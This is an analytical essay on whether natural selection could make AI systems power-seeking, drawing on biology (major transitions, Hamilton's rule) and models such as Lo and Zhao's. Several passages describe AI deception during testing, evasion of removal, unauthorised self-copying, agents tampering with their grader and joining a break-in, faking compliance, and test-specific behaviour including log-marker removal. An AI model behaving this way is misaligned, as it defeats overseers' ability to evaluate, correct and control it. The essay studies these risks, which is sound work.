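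Boudry accepts this risk but points out that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and temperament without knowing any genetics. The precedent is weaker for AI, because an AI may behave differently while someone is testing it, which a poisonous potato does not. A developer also runs the same weights in millions of places at once, so a hidden flaw would be present in all of them rather than in one farmer's field.

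Müller and colleagues add that usefulness trades off against controllability, though they don't elaborate. An agent that asks permission at every step is easy to supervise but slow. If buyers prefer one that works without asking, they are deliberately selecting against control. This is probably the most plausible route to premise 5 under domestication, because it doesn't require selection to be blind or buyers to be mistaken about what they are getting. But a buyer can want an agent that works unsupervised without wanting one that gathers resources for itself, and developers may be able to supply the first without the second.

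Deception would make selection for docility less reliable, because an AI that understood how people were judging it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously, but they reply that an AI would pretend only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to count as Darwinian, they say, successive generations would have to become slightly more selfish without developers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

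The argument is circular if selection is supposed to create selfishness from nothing, but not if training has already produced a few selfish systems and selection only has to make them more common. This change needs no gradual build-up and still meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so Boudry and Friederich are too strict when they say that natural selection would not be involved.

Boudry also argues that deception now lowers an AI's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are competing to make their models better aligned, with scores on alignment tests improving over time. Suppose that 90 out of 100 candidate models are honest and 10 are deceptive, and that tests catch 8 of the deceptive ones. Once developers have discarded those 8, only about 2 per cent of the remaining models are deceptive, down from 10. Domestication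 has reduced deception, but the tests can't detect what remains. If deceptive models had a 10 per cent advantage over honest ones in each later round, they would make up half the population after about 40 rounds. Better tests in the meantime could prevent this, so the outcome depends on whether testing improves faster than deception spreads.

### What happens if control is incomplete

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that partly effective control of reproduction may make matters worse. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their reasoning, imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it. Bacteria and pests have evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides in this way.

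Suppose 10,000 copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet, and one has a trait that helps it evade removal. In each round, the copies multiply tenfold, and defenders then remove 99 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 10 per cent of the resistant ones. The ordinary copies shrink to a tenth of their number each round, while the resistant ones multiply by nine. After four rounds, about one ordinary copy and more than 6,500 resistant ones are left. If no resistant copy had existed at the start or arisen later, the same defence would have almost wiped the program out. The danger therefore depends on premise 4 as much as on selection, because a resistant variant has to be available.

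Boudry largely accepts this point and thinks AIs probably will go feral one day, by accident or through malice. Boudry then expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Computer viruses have been evolving alongside antivirus software for decades without a true catastrophe, although some can mutate their own code. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. People could also use obedient AIs to hunt feral ones. The main exception Boudry allows is a rogue AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which Boudry considers very implausible.

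One reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs still differ from wolves because humans bred their ancestors. They wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AIs might also keep some of their docility, at least until enough generations of competition removed it.

Parasites may be the wrong comparison, however. A parasite that kills its host usually loses what it lives on, which limits the damage it does, but a competitor that doesn't need its rivals has no such limit. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports an example from the April paper. Cyanobacteria, the first organisms to release oxygen by photosynthesis, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life simply by thriving. AI still depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so for now it is more like a parasite,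 though that could change if machines took over this work.

Researchers also disagree about how soon any of this might happen. The April paper said that no known agents could fully replicate themselves, but Müller and colleagues now cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation. They agree that this is not yet evolution. For uncontrolled selection to begin, copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive outside the test.

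In April they asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while people have controlled the whole history of AI. In July they replied that the comparison was about regulation, since stricter rules could have limited the known routes by which animal diseases reach people. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all those routes, because many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

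The biology makes the virus comparison less favourable to Boudry than it seems. Viruses needed a long history of selection because they had no other source of complex abilities, but AI systems get theirs from training and design. An escaped AI system might already be able to break into computers because its developers had trained it to do so.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy led to more deaths from air pollution, but grants that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. This part of the exchange is about how to act under uncertainty and provides no evidence on whether power-seeking systems spread faster.

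The two sides are closer on policy than on biology, and Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They want people to approve each act of replication and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, think control over reproduction must be central and complete. *Robot Evolution* similarly proposed making robots only in a few reproduction centres, where people could count them, test them and halt production. This is easier for robots than for software, because a robot needs a factory, while anyone with enough storage can copy published model weights.

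### An objection that relies on the power of selection

Gould and Lewontin doubted that selection explains as much as biologists thought. Boudry and Friederich raise a different kind of objection, which depends on selection being powerful because they expect people to use it to shape AI systems. They disagree with Hendrycks about which traits selection will favor.

The two criticisms therefore partly conflict, although none of these authors draws this conclusion. If chance often outweighs fitness among a handful of developers, the most docile lineage may disappear because its maker goes bankrupt. If traits come in packages, selecting for helpfulness may also bring something unwanted. Boudry says that today's models are so obedient that they are sycophantic and annoyingly cautious, which suggests that breeding works, though imprecisely. And if some designs rarely arise, a system that is both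 highly capable and reliably docile may not be available to select. If these points are reasons to doubt that competition will produce power-seeking, they are also reasons to doubt that domestication will prevent it.

The conflict is only partial because developers, unlike natural selection, can decide in advance which trait they want, test for it directly, and retrain a model that fails. Belyaev selected foxes for tameness, and they did become tame. Gould and Lewontin objected mostly to guesses about what selection had favoured in the distant past, whereas a breeder at least knows the intended criterion. Selection for docility can be strong if developers apply it consistently and their tests detect what matters. If they relax it to release a product sooner, they can't assume it will keep working, because the market may favour systems they would otherwise have rejected.

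## Major transitions: when selection favours cooperation

Several times in the history of life, organisms that used to compete have become parts of one larger organism, and most of the competition between them has stopped, even though nobody controlled their reproduction. A similar change among AI lineages would count against premise 6 of the selection argument, which is that they compete as separate units, so that one can gain at the expense of the others and of people.

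In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, Eörs Szathmáry, who later co-wrote the warning about evolvable AI, and John Maynard Smith grouped together events in which genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, single cells gave rise to bodies, and some insects came to live in colonies that reproduce as a unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, separates changes in how life stores and passes on information from changes that also create a new kind of individual, one that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. Here, "major transition" means only the second kind, because only that kind turns competitors into parts of a larger individual.

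### Complex cells and bodies

The cells of animals, plants and fungi began as a merger of two microbes. An archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life, gave rise to the nucleus. A bacterium that it engulfed, or that invaded it, became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Rainey (2023) calls the merger an indisputable fact, since nuclear genes resemble those of living archaea and mitochondrial genes resemble those of living bacteria. Mitochondria still copy themselves and have some of their own DNA, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live outside the cell.

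The merger holds because the partners reproduce together. In most animals, offspring get their mitochondria only from their mother, so a mitochondrion leaves descendants only if the egg carrying it does. Rainey expects that harmful conflict would arise if both parents passed on mitochondria. Two strains would then compete inside each offspring, and a strain that copied itself quickly could spread even if it supplied less energy.

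Bodies arose differently, from cells that were already relatives. Rainey describes how this could have started in a pond where oxygen is plentiful only at the surface. Cells that stick to a reed can stay at the surface, and each reed acquires a mat of cells descended from a single founder. Mats eventually grow too heavy and collapse. A cell from a surviving mat then drifts over to the empty reed and founds a new mat.

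Although none of these cells can form a body, the mats now differ from one another, die, and leave offspring mats that resemble them, so selection can act on mats as well as on cells. Fast-growing cells that make a short-lived mat may do worse in the long run than slower-growing cells that put resources into the glue that holds a mat together. Rainey calls the reeds a scaffold because at first they do what a body later does for itself. In the laboratory, bacteria kept under similar conditions have evolved life cycles that alternate between mat-forming cells and dispersing cells.

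Animals no longer need a scaffold. Each one grows from a single fertilised egg, which makes its cells almost genetically identical. Most of these cells can never become an egg or a sperm, so a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only if the whole animal reproduces.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 why relatives help each other. Suppose a gene makes its carrier help another individual. Helping costs the carrier *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring. The gene spreads if

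*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is 0 if the recipient is no more likely to carry it, 1 if the recipient certainly does, and one half for full siblings. Helping that costs one offspring therefore spreads between siblings only if it gives the sibling more than two extra offspring, but between genetically identical cells it spreads if it gives more than one.

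Relatedness can arise without family ties, because it requires only that help go disproportionately to others that carry the same trait. The way a population is divided into groups can be enough to cause this.

In an invented example, half of 200 cells release a nutrient that feeds every cell in their group. Each cell leaves one offspring plus the fraction of producers in its group, minus 0.1 if it is a producer. If all 200 cells live together, producers leave 1.4 offspring each and the others 1.5, so the producers' share falls from 50 to 48.3 per cent.

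If the same cells are divided into two groups of 100, with 80 producers in one and 20 in the other, producers still leave fewer offspring than their neighbours. In the group with 80 producers, each producer leaves 1.7 offspring and each non-producer 1.8. In the other group, the figures are 1.1 and 1.2. The producers' share therefore drops slightly in both groups. But the group with more producers grows so much more that their share of the whole population rises to 54.5 per cent.

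Selection within groups works against the producers, but selection between groups favours them and is stronger here. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average producer lives in a group with 68 per cent producers and the average non-producer in one with 32 per cent, so relatedness is the difference, 0.36. Relatedness times the benefit (0.36 × 1) is greater than the cost (0.1). When all the cells lived together, relatedness was zero.

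Non-producers slowly take over each group, so the producers' gain won't last unless the groups reproduce, preferably from very few cells. If a single cell founds each new group, the group's members are genetically identical, and selection has nothing to act on within the group until a mutation occurs.

Rainey reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell in which people imposed selection between groups. They grew 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red and green cells that were otherwise identical. Every two days they chose half the communities and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had completely taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, both colours survived. The green cells still grew faster within each community, but selection between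 communities outweighed that advantage.

### Cancer

A body's control over its cells can also fail. Cells mutate as an animal grows and ages, so they do not stay identical. If a mutation prevents a cell from responding to the signals that normally stop division, the cell's descendants multiply faster than the surrounding cells and may form a tumour. Selection among cells favours the mutation even though it harms the animal.

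A tumour usually dies with its host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another. These cancers have outlived the animals they started in. They accumulate mutations and evolve as populations of their own, so what was once part of an organism is now an independent parasite on that organism's species.

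So cooperation within a body depends on mechanisms that have to keep working, even after hundreds of millions of years of selection for them. An organisation that runs thousands of AI agents could face a similar problem, though Rainey does not draw this comparison. If the organisation copies whichever agents look most productive, it may multiply those that take credit for others' work or use more than their share of computing time, while the organisation as a whole does worse.

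### Selfish for whom?

The major transitions show that Hendrycks's claim that selection favours selfishness holds only for some population structures. Selection produces both cells that compete for food in a pond and skin cells that die to protect an animal. We cannot tell whether to expect competition or cooperation without knowing who interacts with whom, how alike they are, and whether they reproduce together.

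Still, this refutation is weaker than it looks, because Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an AI's own information. A skin cell's death is selfish in that sense, since it helps the animal pass on the same genes. AIs could behave similarly towards copies of themselves. Two instances of one model have identical weights, so if one gives up its own task to help the other, the other still carries the same information. People do not carry those weights. Hamilton's rule therefore gives a reason to expect copies to cooperate with each other, but not to help people unless something else ties their success to ours.

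Cooperation within a group can make the group more dangerous to others. A wolf can kill a deer because its cells cooperate closely. If premise 6 failed because AI lineages had merged into one, competition between them would end, but people might then face one large competitor instead of several smaller ones.

AI agents have recently acted together against the interests of others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents with the same training and task have obvious reasons to behave alike, so this is not evidence that selection had favoured cooperation between copies.

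### A joint human–AI individual

If people and AIs reproduced together, selection would favour AIs that helped the people they depended on. Rainey's 2023 paper describes a simple way this could happen. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices. Each pair of person and device could then vary, leave offspring and pass on its traits, even though the device could not reproduce by itself. If some combinations led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the pair. Rainey expects that the partners would eventually depend on each other so much that the law would no longer be needed.

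Rainey thinks this is close to what already happens. Phones influence whom people meet, how they look after their health and what they buy, and parents often hand down devices, apps and subscriptions. He suspects copying from one parent would work best, for the same reason as with mitochondria. He also worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit.

In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in an opinion article. They imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI is the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They regard this as speculative but see early signs of it in AI's influence on careers and choice of partner, in how people and AI systems shape each other, and in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.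 They also find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

These signs show dependence, but a joint individual also needs heredity, and here the comparison with today's AI seems weakest. Most people's assistants run on a few companies' models, and a company that releases a new version usually changes it for parents, children and strangers at once. A child's assistant may inherit some settings or records from a parent's, but in most respects it resembles everyone else's. Selection between human–AI pairs would also be far too slow to keep up with new versions. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and at four new versions a year, developers would produce at least a hundred in that time.

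Even if a pair did count as one evolutionary individual, it would not necessarily have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question and asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

### A transition from within

In the standard account of the complex cell, two independent organisms came together. AI has no such independent past, since people made it. Rainey's 2026 paper therefore considers "autogenic" transitions, in which a lineage produces a new component from within itself and later incorporates it into its own system of reproduction. Transmissible cancers also begin inside a lineage, but they break away from it. Rainey describes three possible relationships between people and AI:

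- AI systems persist and change the conditions under which people live and reproduce, but do not reproduce themselves.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did.
- Parents reliably pass AI on to their children, so that it becomes part of how people develop.

Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the description of AI that persists without reproducing, because developers keep retraining and updating them. Such AI can alter human evolution without creating a new individual. The other two relationships could create one, but only if the human-AI combination reproduces and passes on its traits. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper sets out conditions for recognising a transition and does not predict that one will happen.

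The company may be Rainey's most plausible example. Companies vary and compete, but they rarely produce other companies that resemble them, which is why Yudkowsky doubted that they evolve much. AI could change this. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people to work with it, and the new firm would closely resemble its parent. Market competition could then select among combinations of business and AI, and Rainey expects that the successful firms would choose and keep workers who complied with the AI's routines.

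This would happen much faster than selection between parents' and children's devices, because firms would not have to wait for children to grow up. It would also weaken premise 6, since the competing units would include people as well as AI. But the people might not benefit, because the parts lost much of their independence in every known major transition, and the partner that started the process may not end up in charge. Rainey suggests that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

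Hochberg is calmer about such a change, which he says would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. That may be true of the whole, but it doesn't show that the change is good for the parts. Mitochondria have been extremely successful in number of copies, but people generally want more than to be numerous.

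### Replacement instead of merger

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, anticipates a transition in which people lose out to a separate individual instead of becoming part of a new one. Its subtitle is "Threats of a new major transition in evolution", and in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans".

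Their scenario is the only one of the three that fits premise 6, because it depends on AIs and people remaining competitors. It requires AIs to evolve outside human control. To replace people completely, AIs would also have to run their own power stations and chip factories. Neither condition holds yet, and Müller and colleagues accept that the first does not.

They also see resemblances between current AI and earlier transitions. AI systems are growing in scale and complexity, new methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it less clear what counts as one AI. Brooks, the biologist who reviewed their argument in Open Forum, replies that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. He says a new realm of intelligent life, or a close enough symbiosis between people and machines, would count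 as one.

### Helping people as insurance

Selection can favour AIs that help people even if people and AIs do not merge. Lo and Zhao show this with a model in which the two populations stay separate but affect each other's growth.

The individuals in their model are AI instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. In each generation, an instance either spends all its resources on making more instances ("self-directed" behaviour) or spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people ("aligned" behaviour). All the instances in a lineage inherit the same probability of choosing aligned behaviour.

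Helping humanity in general gives an AI lineage no competitive advantage. If helpful AIs make people richer, and richer people support more AIs of every kind, selfish lineages gain as much as helpful ones without putting any resources into helping. To spread, helpful lineages need a benefit that the others don't get.

That benefit can come from disasters. Instances of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a fault, a power failure or a shutdown can affect them all at once. Lo and Zhao assume that this happens in each generation with probability *p*, and that people can then restore instances. If people preferentially restore the ones that helped them, aligned behaviour is a slight disadvantage in normal times but an advantage after a disaster.

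Suppose that a disaster occurs in one generation out of 50 (*p* = 0.02), that helping costs a tenth of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.1), that people restore only helpful instances, and that AIs cannot restore themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest at first but dies out in the first disaster. One that always helps gives up a tenth of its growth in every normal generation. The lineage that does best in the long run helps some of the time. If a share *f* of its instances help, its average logarithmic growth depends on

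0.02 × log *f* + 0.98 × log(1 − 0.1*f*)

which is highest at *f* = 0.2. In this simple case the best share is just *p*/*c*, or 0.02/0.1. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, avoiding a rare collapse is worth more than a slightly higher average.

Real restoration would be less selective. Lo and Zhao call the accuracy of people's targeting *s*: people restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *k* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a proportion of what people provide, the favoured share becomes

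*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Mistaken restoration and self-restoration both reduce *f*, because both give selfish instances some of the protection without the cost. With the same *p* and *c*, the formula gives these shares of helpful behaviour:

| Accuracy of targeting | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | Self-restoration at 20% of human capacity |
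|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, selection therefore favours no help if targeting is less than about 86 per cent accurate, even if AIs depend completely on people for restoration. It also favours no help once AIs can restore themselves at about 20 per cent of human capacity, even if targeting is perfect.

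People can do better by also rewarding helpful AIs in normal times. If the reward is *B*, as a fraction of an instance's normal yield, selection favours helping all the time when

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

This is Hamilton's rule with accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90 per cent accuracy and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough for selection to favour helping. AIs and people don't need to share any genes or weights, as long as the benefits go mostly to the AIs that help.

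### How the insurance can lapse

Selection can remove both conditions that make helping worthwhile. A lineage may build its own backups instead of earning people's goodwill. In Lo and Zhao's model, once resources put into backups protect the lineage more than the same resources put into helping, the favoured behaviour switches suddenly and the lineage stops helping altogether.

Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount in total, each AI gets less as the number of AIs rises, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. If AIs can keep multiplying without human help, the share each one gets from people eventually becomes too small to be worth earning.

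Accurate targeting can decay too. Checking which AIs were helpful takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit from the helpful AIs. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone benefits equally, people who check will always become rarer. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only when enough people already do it to make AIs behave better.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable trait that spreads through differences in how fast human populations grow. That would take many human generations, and AI is very unlikely to develop that slowly. But companies face the same temptation to leave checking to others, and it could affect them within a year or two. A firm that pays for careful evaluation of its AI systems makes the whole market safer, including for rivals that save money by not doing it.

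Direct control is only a partial substitute. Lo and Zhao find that penalties produce real compliance only in a middle range. Weak penalties do not deter self-directed behaviour, while strong ones make it more advantageous to fake compliance or escape the control. If people later lift the restrictions and do not favour helpful systems in some other way, the good behaviour gradually disappears.

### Enough help to survive

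Selection may favour AIs that give people some help, but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects increase as AIs become more numerous relative to people. Humans then survive only if a minimum share of AI activity is aligned. That minimum is one half if a unit of aligned activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and if AI's influence can grow without limit.

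In the example above, the insurance supports AIs helping people at most 20 per cent of the time. If AIs could outgrow people without any human help, the human population in the model would shrink towards zero while AIs continued to help at or below that rate.

Luck can decide the outcome in less extreme cases. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AIs, which made helping more worthwhile, and that help let the human population grow further. A shrinking population could likewise receive less help and shrink further. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of disasters from the same starting point. In 52 per cent of them, the human population entered the cycle of growth within ten human generations. In the two runs shown in detail, people survived when five disasters struck the AIs in the first human generation, but declined when only one did, because the AI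 population then grew too fast.

The outlook is much better if AIs cannot restore themselves at all, because the model's human population then cannot shrink to nothing. As the human population declines, it restores fewer AIs, so disasters reduce the AI population and its harmful influence falls. The AIs' dependence on people therefore protects people even when AIs don't help them enough.

These results rely on strong assumptions. The AIs in Lo and Zhao's model do not plan, bargain or anticipate how people will respond. Their behaviour is either helpful or self-directed, and Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed behaviour harms people, although an AI that made more copies of itself might simply be popular. They also assume that people restore AIs according to whether those AIs have benefited humanity. A company whose data centre fails will more likely restart everything that earns money. If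 that amounts to restoring AIs indiscriminately, the model predicts that they will not help people at all.

The insurance mechanism also needs instances of the same lineage to choose independently, so that some help while others don't, but copies of one model may all behave alike. Lo and Zhao point out that a lineage whose instances all act together usually does best by always taking the same action. By their formula, with the disaster rate and cost used above and no self-restoration, such a lineage would never help people unless targeting were more than about 99.4 per cent accurate, in which case it would always help.

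Finally, the model measures human success by population size, so a future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had no say in anything would count as coexistence.

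## How to test whether selection produced an AI's trait

A mathematical model can show what selection would do to AI systems under given assumptions, but it takes a different kind of evidence to show that selection actually produced a particular trait. Biologists have tried to work out what that evidence should be ever since Gould and Lewontin accused them of accepting stories because they were plausible. Much of the biologists' answer also applies to AI.

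### Comparing a trait with the best possible one

*Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) distinguishes three easily confused claims about a trait. The weakest is that selection played some role in the trait's evolution, which Orzack and Sober think is true of most traits. A stronger claim is that selection was an important cause, so that anyone who ignored it would mispredict the trait. The strongest is that selection alone explains the trait and that it is the best of the alternatives available to the organism.

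Suppose a theory predicts that a wasp should produce 80 per cent daughters, and real wasps produce 60 per cent. The theory gets the direction of the bias right, so selection was probably important, but the wasps are not at the predicted optimum. Orzack and Sober therefore want researchers to compare predictions with data numerically and to decide in advance what would count as failure. Without such a standard, researchers can disagree about whether the same data fit. Two biologists wrote that predictions of wasp sex ratios held with "incredible precision", while another saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, data on fig wasps usually support the predicted direction but seldom the predicted numbers.

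An average can also match the optimum when no individual does. Suppose the best strategy is to do one thing 40 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of individuals always do the first and the rest always do the second, the population has the right average, but no individual follows the best strategy. Researchers therefore have to observe the same individuals repeatedly. Orzack and Sober give digger wasps as a good example. About a dozen times in her six-week adult life, a female either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug. In a New Hampshire population, the mix of the two behaviours matched a model's prediction, and females did not differ significantly from one another. The same model did not fit another population.

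Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, consider this whole approach seriously flawed. One of their objections, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that a model of the optimum is the wrong tool for testing whether selection was important, because whether a trait is optimal is a separate question. This objection is convincing for AI because the selection argument needs competition to make power-seeking common, not to produce systems that seek the optimal amount of power. There is also rarely an optimum to compare with. Lo and Zhao's formula for how often AIs should help people is an exception, because an experimenter could set the disaster rate and the cost of helping and check whether the predicted share appears.

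### Null models and repeated experiments

One can test for selection by asking what would have happened without it, rather than how close the trait is to perfection. One way to do this is to model drift, and another is to repeat the experiment, because selection should push every population the same way while chance pushes them in different directions.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them under identical conditions. After 10,000 generations, all twelve had become fitter and had larger cells. If a trait had been equally likely to increase or decrease in each population, the chance of it increasing in all twelve would have been 1 in 4,096. Lenski's team also froze samples along the way, so they could thaw the ancestor, grow it in the same flask as its descendants and measure directly which multiplied faster. Even so, the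 larger cells may have been a by-product of faster growth.

AI developers keep the weights of old models, so they could run the same kind of contest, but the old model would also have to do the work that customers want now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds two warnings. Evidence supports a hypothesis only in comparison with its rivals, so a test that leaves out a serious rival can't strongly support selection. Related species may also share a trait because they inherited it from one ancestor, in which case they don't provide independent evidence. The same must be true of AI models, so if twenty models fine-tuned from one parent all resist correction, that is closer to one observation than to twenty.

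### Five questions for an AI trait

These methods suggest five questions to ask before concluding that selection produced a trait in AI systems. The biologists did not develop the methods with AI in mind.

1. Which variants compete, and what passes to the next version when one succeeds?
2. Do later versions inherit the trait?
3. Does the trait itself help variants to spread, compared with rivals that are equally capable?
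4. Does the trait become more common than it would if chance decided which variants to copy?
5. Does the same result appear when someone repeats the process from the same starting point?

To answer the fourth question, researchers need a random-selection control. They choose the parents at random but keep everything else the same, including the way new variants arise. Any change in the trait that still occurs is due to drift or to biased inheritance.

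"Selection" can refer to different processes. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of a single model as development, like the growth of an embryo, and uses "selection" only for what happens among lineages of models. Mallen and Shlegeris describe training itself as selection among computations inside a network. Either usage is reasonable, but evidence of selection in one sense doesn't establish selection in the other. For example, training could strengthen a tendency that makes the finished model unpopular.

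### Digital evolution

All five questions are easiest to answer for programs that evolve inside a computer. The ecologist Thomas Ray created the best-known example, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and placed it in a block of memory where copying sometimes introduced errors. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

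Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared in Tierra. These parasites had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. They were shorter, so they took less time to copy. Ray could test whether they depended on their neighbours by isolating a parasite, which then failed to reproduce, and by putting it back among hosts, where it succeeded. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next. Tierra therefore shows that exploitation can evolve from very simple beginnings when copying is the only measure of success. But its programs were tiny, and no customer or developer could reject them.

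*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers in this field. Many are about selection for the wrong thing. For example, when Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, some evolved tall bodies and gained speed by falling over.

The story most relevant to AI safety comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it outpaced its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while, then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to use their fast routines only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck.

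None of these organisms understood anything about tests, but selection for passing a test was enough to produce behaviour specific to it. Selection similarly rewarded the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers from its logs. However, researchers contributed these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour arises.

More recent work has replaced Ray's short programs with language models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), one lineage of models evolved to do better at a simple block-catching task. Its score rose from 0.475 to 0.9 in 41 steps and reached the maximum of 1 at step 107. A similar search without a language model improved about as fast. Another lineage carried a story that had no effect on fitness, and the story's meaning moved away from the ancestor's. Other unselected features also changed, including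 parts of the copying system. Such features are a built-in control because they show that a trait can change a great deal without selection acting on it.

### A market with a control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far on competing AI agents. In each run, 20 agents answered one hard arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

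Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, accuracy didn't matter, but each token of output (a word or a piece of one) cost 1 unit. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, with instructions to vary it but not to improve it. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or how well they were doing, so they could not have been scheming to survive.

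The control kept the copying and rewording but removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. Pilgrim's team ran each version ten times:

| | Fine for wrong answers | Charge for tokens | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
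| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The control matters because accuracy rose by 29 points even when nothing rewarded it, so selection may not explain all of the 57-point rise in the first market. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out that the rewording itself tends to produce more elaborate prompts. Selection still made a difference, because final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the control. The market also replaced far fewer agents, so rewording had fewer chances to make prompts more elaborate there.

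The effect of charging for tokens is clearer, because selection worked against the direction of change in the control. An agent that used 310 tokens per answer lost 210 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Terse agents survived but were inaccurate, because a model that works through a calculation step by step writes more and makes fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Accuracy therefore collapsed as a by-product of selection for terseness, although nothing in the market penalised accuracy itself.

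Another check is to compare the number of surviving lineages with the number expected from drift, since even random replacement eliminates some. By a standard calculation that Pilgrim and colleagues do not give, about 50 random replacements among 20 agents should leave roughly six founding lineages, close to the 6.7 in the control. The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at the same rate but ended with 1.3. The accuracy market had so few bankruptcies that chance alone would have left about ten lineages, but only five remained.

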